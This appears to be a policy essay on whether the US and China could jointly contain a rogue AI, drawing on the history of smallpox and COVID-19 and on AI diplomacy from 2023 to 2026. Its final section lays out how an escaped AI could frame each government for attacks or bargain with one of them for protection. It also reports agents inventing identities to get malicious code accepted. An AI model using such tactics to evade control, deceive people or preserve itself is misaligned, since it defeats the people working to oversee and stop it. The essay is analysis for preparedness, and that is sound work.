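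The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. WHO expected other countries to want more than its word that the disease was gone before they gave up vaccination. It waited at least two years after the last known case in each area, then sent commissions of independent scientists, some of whom it chose because they were sceptical. Indonesia set a precedent by letting its commission go anywhere, read any record and question anyone. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states endorsed its finding in May 1980.

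These inspections are a better model for clearing a rogue AI out of ordinary networks than out of secret facilities, because the commissioners were looking for sick people in villages and hospitals, not searching military laboratories for the virus.

### The Soviet smallpox weapon

While it was donating vaccine, the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon. In 1992, Ken Alibek, a senior official of its biological weapons programme who had moved to the United States, revealed that it had produced a highly lethal strain and secretly stored a large amount, according to the history website Not Even Past. He later wrote that the Soviet military kept about 20 tonnes of smallpox ready for use, and that its preferred strain came from India, where Soviet doctors had been helping to fight the disease.

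Outsiders have not been able to confirm everything Alibek said, but other evidence supports his main claim. In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. Moscow did not tell WHO. A former Soviet deputy health minister said decades later that a weapons test on a nearby island had infected someone on a passing ship, though some scientists think the outbreak was natural. Igor Domaradsky, who worked in the weapons programme, wrote in his memoirs that Viktor Zhdanov, who had proposed eradicating smallpox, chaired the programme's secret scientific council.

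The Soviet Union continued its weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Eradication made smallpox more useful as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating. *A Pox on Smallpox*, a review of Henderson's memoir in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this new vulnerability a dark irony.

The Soviet vaccine still protected people and helped eradicate smallpox. A government can keep every promise in a joint campaign against a threat and still turn that threat into a weapon. China or the United States could likewise remove a rogue AI from its hospitals and power stations but keep a copy in a military laboratory. Either could decide to do this late in the campaign, because a program that had beaten the other side's best defences would be very tempting to study.

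Even a copy of the AI that a government kept for honest research would be dangerous. In 1978, less than a year after the last natural case, smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected and killed a medical photographer. The United States and Russia still hold official stocks of the virus and have repeatedly put off destroying them, saying they need the virus for research.

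### US–China health cooperation before COVID-19

Communist China took no part in the decisions to eradicate smallpox, because it did not join WHO until the 1970s. It began working closely with American health agencies after SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that emerged in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials concealed the scale of that outbreak for months. Afterwards, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Henderson's former agency, helped China train epidemiologists and improve its influenza monitoring.

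This cooperation produced results. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of a new bird flu, H7N9, on 31 March 2013, the day China announced the first human infections. They soon sent samples to the CDC. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, China and the United States both sent medical teams and military personnel to West Africa, and they later supported a new public health agency for the African Union. By February 2020, they were arguing about that agency too, because American officials feared that China would use its headquarters, which China was building, for spying.

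The CDC's staff in Beijing had also shrunk, from about 47 to 14 in the three years before the pandemic, according to Reuters. An American epidemiologist who trained Chinese colleagues inside China's disease control agency left in July 2019, and Washington did not replace her. The CDC denied that this made any difference. It might not have made much, since officials in Wuhan were slow to tell even the national agency. But a trusted American at the agency could have asked questions in the first week of January.

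### Delayed information

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause. WHO learned of it from the internet. Within days, Robert Redfield, the head of America's disease control agency, reached his Chinese counterpart, George Gao, by phone to discuss the outbreak, whereas American officers who phoned China's military in 2001 had got no answer.

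His access to information was limited. On 3 January, China's health ministry told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission, and to hand over or destroy their samples. Several Chinese laboratories had already sequenced some or all of the virus. One Beijing scientist had submitted a nearly complete sequence to an American public database on 28 December, as a congressional committee revealed four years later. The database's staff asked for missing technical details, received no reply and did not publish the sequence, so American officials did not know it was in their own system.

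On 11 January, a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai released the sequence without permission. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. American officials had been offering to send experts since early January, but the first two arrived in mid-February, as members of a WHO mission.

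Chinese officials had several reasons to delay sharing information about COVID-19. Local leaders feared punishment for reporting bad news, the national government wanted to control the announcement, and some scientists were unsure how the virus spread. None of these reasons required hostility to the United States. An AI company and its government might delay for the same reasons, and their rival could still take the delay as a sign of bad faith.

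### Blame

In March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. President Trump began calling it "the Chinese virus". Later that month, the G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States insisted on the name "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until July to support a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic, mainly because the American and Chinese governments disagreed over whether the text should mention the WHO.

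The rivalry also extended to vaccines. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discourage people in the Philippines from taking a Chinese vaccine. During the smallpox campaign, by contrast, Henderson had quietly dealt with faults in Soviet vaccine to avoid embarrassing the Soviets.

WHO tried to handle China much as Henderson had handled the Soviet Union. Its leaders praised Beijing in public and pressed it for data in private, as recordings obtained by the Associated Press later showed. But where Henderson had kept quiet about faulty vaccine, they were keeping quiet about a government withholding information on an epidemic that was about to spread worldwide. When the Americans found out how little China had shared, they accused WHO of covering for it. Trump suspended US funding for WHO in April 2020 and announced that the United States would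 leave. Biden reversed the decision to leave, but Trump ordered withdrawal again when he returned to office, and it took effect in January 2026.

### The dispute over where COVID-19 came from

An international team organised by WHO visited Wuhan in early 2021 and judged it "extremely unlikely" that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded that the question needed more study and that the team had struggled to get raw data. That July, China rejected a plan for a second phase of the investigation that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories.

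In June 2025, another group of WHO advisers concluded that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had jumped from animals to people. They could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about its laboratories' work and safety measures. WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the virus's origin.

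American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. By early 2025, the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, none with high confidence, while several other agencies had leaned towards an animal origin. Politicians have been less cautious. In April 2025, the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin, and the Chinese government published a paper suggesting that investigators look in the United States. In 2026, more than six years after the first cases, the two governments still had no shared account of the origin, and the United States had left the World Health Organization, through which they might have agreed on one.

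Nobody was blamed for smallpox, which had been killing people for thousands of years. COVID-19 was new, and someone might have been responsible for the outbreak. A rogue AI would probably cause a worse dispute over blame, because it would certainly be man-made. Investigators could compare its software with the suspected company's files, which might be faster than tracing a virus to an infected animal. But the company's government could withhold those files, as China withheld laboratory records. Some officials would also suspect that the AI had been released deliberately, as they do with other cyberattacks.

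### Days instead of decades

Twenty-two years passed between Zhdanov's speech and the final declaration on smallpox. The campaign succeeded despite eight years of neglect, sometimes faulty vaccine and governments that hid outbreaks, because the virus spread slowly and its biology hardly changed. If a country refused to cooperate one year, Henderson's staff could try again the next.

In early 2020, the two governments had weeks to act. Their scientists knew each other, WHO already had an office in Beijing, and officials could reach one another by telephone. But the governments had not committed in advance to release certain facts immediately, even if doing so made one of them look bad. COVID-19 was a far greater danger to both countries than smallpox had been to the superpowers, yet relations between the two countries got worse. Each could also close its borders and look for its own vaccine,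 so neither was sure that it needed the other.

An intermediary helped most when it had its own staff, laboratories and money, and when neither rival was accusing the other of causing the problem. No international organisation has a network for examining an escaped AI that is comparable to WHO's laboratory network for disease, and none could count on access to the American and Chinese companies that build the most capable models. Even an organisation willing to help would need time to learn how a model behaves, while the model's developers would guard the details more closely than anyone guarded the smallpox vaccine.

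Chinese laboratories had most of the new coronavirus's sequence about two weeks before it was made public. Smallpox took roughly that long to pass from one person to the next. If an AI company in one country waited two weeks to tell a rival country how to identify its escaped model, the rival might be searching for copies that no longer matched the description.

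## US–China rivalry and agreements on AI, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline on which either government could warn the other within minutes that a model had escaped. The two countries were then in a contest over chips, models and hacking, and any official who receives a warning will read it with that contest in mind.

### Chips

In October 2022, the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. A year later, it extended the ban to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, had made to stay within the limits. American officials said the chips could help China's armed forces, while Chinese officials said Washington was trying to hold back their country's development.

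President Trump has both loosened and tightened the rules. In December 2025, he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building up its own chip industry.

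On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened its chip export controls. The new restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. President Biden had also tightened the controls close to meetings with Xi, a month before they met in California in 2023 and about two weeks after they met in Peru in 2024.

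Some chips reach China despite the controls. According to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that his company had broken no trade laws.

Smuggled chips would complicate a joint response. A Chinese company that had obtained its chips illegally would not want anyone to list the machines in its data centre, even to find copies of a rogue AI. Such a list would also show Washington how well its export controls were working, so Beijing could suspect that this was Washington's real reason for requesting it.

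China uses export controls too. On 22 June 2026, it restricted exports to ten American organisations, including two producers of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. It also put 46 American companies on a government procurement blacklist to retaliate against the Pentagon for labelling Chinese technology companies as military-linked, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026).

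### Copied models, open models and hacking

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which developers train their own model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025. White House officials made the accusation more broadly after another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In September, the US government published a cybersecurity warning about the practice, according to the Center for American Progress.

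Fear of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, gives American companies a reason to reveal as little as possible about how their models behave. Distillation could also mislead investigators, because a model trained this way can pick up the other model's habits. An escaped Chinese model might therefore leave traces that seemed to point to an American company.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their best models closed. China has made open models central to its AI diplomacy, and in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the launch, Xi promoted openness but also said that AI must always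 stay under human control. Some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict open models if they became a security problem.

The Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open models, but American technology companies objected. The administration then exempted these models from its unpublished framework for checking frontier models before release. As a result, Chinese models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. In June, the government used export controls to keep Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for weeks, but it has taken no comparable action against a Chinese model.

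Bessent nevertheless called Chinese models "dangerous" in November and said attackers were using them. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chinese officials can answer that the models that broke out of their test environments in the summer were American. Each government can point to real attacks involving the other country's models, and each has a commercial reason to do so.

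### "The Chinese won't pause"

Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked it above safety and unemployment, and added that China was willing to talk about AI only because the United States was in front. Guancha accused him in its headline of talking nonsense. In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

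On 8 September, less than two weeks before he opened AI talks with China, Bessent rejected a pause in AI development. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he meant this, he is like the hunter in Jervis's story who leaves his post because he expects the others to leave theirs. That hunter might stay if the others could reassure him. But Bessent may prefer to keep racing even if China stops. In that case the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance from Beijing would not help. The Center for American Progress allows for both interpretations, and Bessent's public statements don't establish which is right.

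According to *MAD problem*, some people in the American technology industry think the first country to build a self-improving AI could gain an enormous strategic advantage, whereas Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. A government that shares the Chinese experts' view can tolerate being a few months behind its rival, but it may also be slower to treat an escaped model as a threat to the country's survival.

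China's state broadcaster, CCTV, called for separating security threats from technological competition, and many observers took this as one of Beijing's conditions for the talks. The call is reasonable, but a Chinese model that is very good at hacking is both a threat and a competitor. Bessent combines the two issues when he calls Chinese models dangerous and concludes that American companies must keep their lead.

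CCTV demanded that Washington scrutinise its own companies first, which the Center for American Progress thinks is mostly happening already. Attorneys general in several American states are investigating OpenAI over the July break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Audits in one state, more than a year away, may not impress Chinese officials. But CCTV also raised the possibility of jointly testing capabilities that could do serious harm, which goes further than anything either government has agreed to.

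### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in England. It mentioned "unintended issues of control" as well as deliberate misuse. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed in California that their governments would hold talks on AI.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. They did not set a date to meet again. A few weeks later, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed the kind of hotline that the two countries agreed to more than two years afterwards.

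At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute this, but even this agreement took a long diplomatic effort, partly because Chinese officials often suspect that American proposals for reducing risk are attempts to hold China back. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in Lima that the president had tried to keep competition from turning into conflict and to leave room for work on shared interests (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

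Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise it made in Lima, and both could keep it without changing what they do. The promise would still be useful in an AI emergency. If a rogue AI had damaged warning systems or sent false orders, both sides would want to believe that a person in the other capital had to approve a launch. But it would not help anyone find or stop the AI.

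### Beijing, New York and Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone two years without such a dialogue. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

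The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that the White House adopted Xi's new phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' summaries of the summit and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase. The American summary listed deals, while the Chinese summary set out a doctrine about how great powers should treat each other.

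Over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent had told his New York audience that China was talking because it was behind. In both explanations, the other side is willing to talk because it is weak, which makes it tempting to wait for better terms.

The American agenda was mostly about people misusing AI. In late August, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. Reuters reported that the United States also wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information.

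On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides did not discuss chip controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of consultations on the economy and trade. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, although they had held earlier talks on AI in Geneva.

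The presidents met that day, 24 September. That morning, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg observes that Trump's public position and his government's private diplomacy were not fully consistent. A Chinese official trying to judge whether the US government took the danger seriously would have had to choose between the president's posts and his Treasury secretary's proposal.

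### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
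|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

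According to the White House, the two countries had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and contains no such agreement. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the choice of term is unlikely to matter much. However, researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the escaped system was not capable enough to count.

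The two governments' texts on the channel are almost identical and equally short. The Chinese version has one sentence on it, in the seventh of eight items. The governments announced the channel less than a week after Bessent proposed it, probably because they had left the difficult parts for later.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, summed up the AI results differently, saying the two presidents had agreed to use their dialogue well and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A rogue AI is a different problem, because no person is misusing it. Bessent's agenda also emphasized misuse. Xi's repeated phrase about human control comes closer to the problem of a rogue AI, but neither published text includes it.

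### What would happen when someone used the channel

Suppose the American company in the earlier example finds its agents on the shipping firm's servers in Ningbo. The channel applies only if this counts as an incident, a word the published texts don't define. In September, Bessent described a system for incidents related to national security. In November, he spoke of "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the governments announced the deal, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear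 which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

The servers in Ningbo would probably qualify under any of these descriptions, but other cases are harder to classify. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but the victim was an American company, so Washington could have decided that it didn't concern China. If criminals in a third country modified an open-weight Chinese model and lost control of it, Beijing could reasonably deny that the model was still Chinese.

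The word "incident" might cover a near miss in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with help from a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when a closer review caught the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the report had "almost started a war". This account comes from *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that relies on reporting by CNN.

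No model had escaped, and the people involved could have stopped at any time. But the mistake involved an AI system, affected national security and was extremely serious for China. If the channel covers such cases, each military would have to report its own embarrassing errors, which neither is likely to do. Otherwise, the two governments need a definition that excludes these cases, which would be difficult to agree on even with goodwill. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who says the meaning of "loss of control" varies widely even within China.

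A rule limited to a country's own models would also leave out the most useful early message. Investigators who find an unknown AI in Ohio may not know whose it is, and would want to send Beijing a description and ask whether any Chinese laboratory recognised it. Bessent's description covers a country reporting on its own models, but not this kind of inquiry.

Even with a fast line between the capitals, warnings could still arrive late, because in both countries a company would normally know before the government that its model had escaped. Neither published text requires companies to report anything. Companies can also be slow to recognize their own models' involvement, as in July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its models with the break-in.

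The two governments also have not announced who would staff the channel, as EconoTimes noted in mid-November. The published description would fit a room with officers on duty all night, an email address at a ministry, or the mobile phones of two senior officials. If the channel relies on the phones, an alert sent at noon in Washington would arrive in Beijing after midnight, and someone would have to decide whether to wake a vice premier about a problem at a shipping company.

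The September texts impose no duty on whoever receives an alert, whereas the memorandum that set up the Moscow hotline obliged each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Beijing wouldn't have to acknowledge a warning, inspect the servers, report back or keep the contents secret. Without a promise of secrecy, an American company might urge its government not to send an alert, because Beijing could publish it or use it as grounds for punishing the company.

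The governments may have settled some of these points privately. Confidential rules could work well as long as the officials on duty knew them, but companies would not know when to report unless they had seen the rules too.

### A line run by trade officials

Diplomats and security officials ran the AI talks in 2024, but the two governments' economic officials ran them in 2026. Bessent told his New York audience in June that he was a key figure in American AI policy and the main official responsible for economic relations with China. His counterpart, He Lifeng, leads China's trade negotiations.

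This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng had met often, could reach their presidents quickly and had kept talking through several tariff fights. The Chinese text from September praises the positive role of the trade consultations. China has repeatedly cut off military talks to show displeasure, so AI warnings may be safer in a channel that both sides need for business.

On the other hand, a Treasury secretary does not command the people who would respond to a rogue AI. In the United States, they work for cyber defence agencies, the military and private laboratories. Chinese trade officials likewise have no authority over the armed forces or the security services. If the first signs of the AI looked like a military attack, military officers in both countries would use other lines of communication. The Chinese text from September includes a separate promise that the two militaries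 will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Having a second line would help only if the people on both lines gave the same account of events.

The same officials would also be bargaining over other issues. In the autumn of 2026, these included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, farm exports and investment. The officials had kept chip controls out of the AI talks, but they would still have them in mind. A Chinese negotiator who had just failed to get the controls loosened might be slow to help an American company recover its agents, and might even ask for something in return.

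According to CSIS's *Don't Blink*, Trump likes to deal with Xi directly, whereas Xi prefers envoys to work matters out before leaders speak. In an emergency, Trump might call Xi while Xi's officials were still waiting for a technical report from their American counterparts. If junior staff used the channel regularly, that would suit Xi's preference without stopping Trump from calling.

### Shenzhen and Miami

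On 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings, but he warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules for AI at the gathering.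 Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements. No such agreement appears in Xinhua's account. If Bessent is right, the promise goes well beyond the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

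It is hard to tell how much further the promise goes, because Bessent described it in several ways. He first said that it applied to "any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and finally that a human must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". A drone that chooses its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the others. A program that automatically breaks into foreign servers to delete a rogue AI might or might not count as a major military action.

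Xinhua may have left out what Bessent described, since summaries of such meetings omit a lot. But a promise that only one side has described is much harder to invoke than the Lima promise, which both governments published in similar words. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions the separate session of the AI dialogue that both governments had planned for November, or adds any detail about the incident channel.

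Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to complete the tariff cuts and decide what happens to their trade truce there, according to AsiaOne, so they will have less time to discuss AI.

### What analysts expect

The Center for American Progress argues that the US and Chinese governments can cooperate without trusting each other, as long as each understands how badly it would suffer if humans lost control of frontier AI. In its view, a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so the party would cooperate to protect itself. The think tank also sees the Trump administration's sudden move to control the release of American models as proof that Washington can change course when danger is obvious.

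This argument is persuasive about motives, but in a stag hunt each side must also expect the other to join. The think tank quotes a practical answer from Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, who suggests that Americans could influence China just by honestly showing what they observe and what they are doing about it.

Sullivan, who worked to preserve the American lead in AI, makes a related case in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He expects the race to intensify and thinks this is why the two countries need diplomacy. He considers meetings between unofficial experts useful, but says, "There is no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement" (Sullivan). His own record includes both competition and diplomacy. While he was in office, the United States tightened chip controls, held the Geneva talks and got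 the statement in Lima, but failed to arrange a second round of talks.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis in the title of their article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit (*Before the first AI crisis*). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, found that American and Chinese officials can sustain talks on shared risks if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both get something useful out of it. The September agreement did poorly on the first two conditions, because it set a date for one more exchange rather than a schedule, and its subject, "risks and benefits", covers nearly everything about AI.

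Sceptics worry more that the talks will go too far than that they will fail. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks, including on crisis channels, but opposes any enforceable limit on American AI. It warns that the treaties limiting navies after the First World War and banning biological weapons also began with talks. The biological weapons treaty is a strong example, because the Soviet Union signed it but kept its smallpox programme. R Street's objection doesn't apply to an incident channel, because that limits nobody's AI. It would apply to a joint shutdown of data centres, which a serious emergency might require.

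The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged, and that future meetings would manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. Events since then have been consistent with this. The forecast still leaves room for cooperation against a rogue AI, because the United States warned Moscow about terrorism without first resolving the main conflicts between them.

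Chinese analysts who write for foreign readers mostly favour cooperation. Xiao says, "Practical cooperation should exist alongside competition". A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, also called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down.

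Others raise safety to criticise Washington. After the near miss with the Chinese ship, Shen Yi, another Fudan scholar, told the Global Times that the American military runs risks when it puts speed ahead of checking. The point is fair, but it also suits a newspaper that wants to present the United States as the reckless party.

These writers work at Chinese universities and institutes, where openly contradicting Xi would be risky, so their agreement with him on human control is weak evidence of what they privately expect. It is better evidence of what Chinese officials are willing to let people hear. Xi said in September that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). A Chinese official who wanted to respond to an American warning about a rogue AI could quote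 that statement to a suspicious superior. An American official in the same position could quote Bessent's speech of 10 November, but would also have to contend with the president's post about leaving AI exactly where it is.

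## How a rogue AI could exploit the rivalry

A capable rogue AI might work out how the United States and China were likely to respond, and use their distrust of each other to keep them from cooperating. By contrast, smallpox spread the same way regardless of relations between Washington and Moscow, and the uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk stayed in its warehouse while governments negotiated over it.

A rogue AI might have read the rival governments' plans for countering it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that developers train AI on public discussions of how to counter malicious AI and on methods for detecting it. Such an AI could learn from RAND's exercise how much the American response might depend on whether officials blamed China. The same paper doubts that governments could deter a powerful AI that nobody controls, because threats of sanctions or retaliation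 might not affect it. But an AI that could bargain with governments would have to weigh gains and losses, so it might also respond to some threats.

Nobody has reported an AI trying to turn two governments against each other, so the case for worrying rests mostly on argument and fiction. The evidence concerns some of the skills an AI would need. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) uses theories of crime to study incidents in which AI agents broke rules between May and September 2026. In each group of incidents, agents that could not reach a goal by permitted means used other means, without hostility towards the people they harmed. An agent facing repeated attempts to shut it down might similarly discover that it lasts longer when its opponents blame each other. This is an extrapolation, since the agents of 2026 were mostly trying to finish tasks.

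### Making an attack look like the rival's

A rogue AI could copy the tools and habits of Chinese hackers when it attacked American networks, and those of American hackers when it attacked Chinese ones. Russian hackers did something similar when they framed North Korea for their attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. The deception would only need to keep the two governments accusing each other while the AI spread, even if they eventually saw through it.

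A rogue AI could also cause trouble without framing anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Two countries might then go to war, each expecting to win. They add that advanced AI would make large-scale deception easier, including for third parties. A rogue AI hiding in both countries' military networks would be an unusually well-informed third party.

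There is some evidence that AI agents will use false identities to deceive people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models and deliberately gave them internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. They invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Posing as a foreign intelligence service for weeks would be much harder. The AI would have to know what investigators look for, and thousands of copies would have to avoid revealing the deception.

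The weakness of this approach is that the AI has to plant evidence implicating China for American investigators and evidence implicating the United States for Chinese investigators. If the investigators compared their evidence, they would probably notice that both attacks used the same underlying software. Each government also knows whether it ordered an attack, although it can't easily prove that to the other. The deception therefore works best against governments that have stopped sharing evidence.

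### Offering one government a bargain

In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American intelligence agencies draw up plans in case an AI goes rogue. Their main worry is that it will escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. It could offer the adversary hacking tools, scientific results or a rival's military secrets, and ask in return only to be kept running.

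Governments have accepted dangerous partners before. In April 1917, Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train because it hoped he would weaken Russia, its enemy in the First World War. The Bolsheviks took power that November and made peace with Germany the following March. German leaders did not want a communist revolution at home, but they cared more about winning the war.

Even a modest offer from the AI could undermine cooperation. In the earlier payoff example, governments that ignore relative gains will join against certain catastrophe however little they trust each other. If the AI promises each of them a benefit worth 10 points for staying out, each will join only if it is at least 43% sure that the other will. If the promised benefit is worth more than 23 points, neither will join.

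These figures assume that the government believes the offer, but it would have good reasons to doubt it. Once the AI had spread to other countries, the host government could no longer make it keep its promises. The AI would have a similar problem, because the host could take the hacking tools and then switch off the servers. The AI might also be making the same offer to the other government, which either side could discover by asking. A host that needed large data centres to run the AI would risk an attack from any rival that found out.

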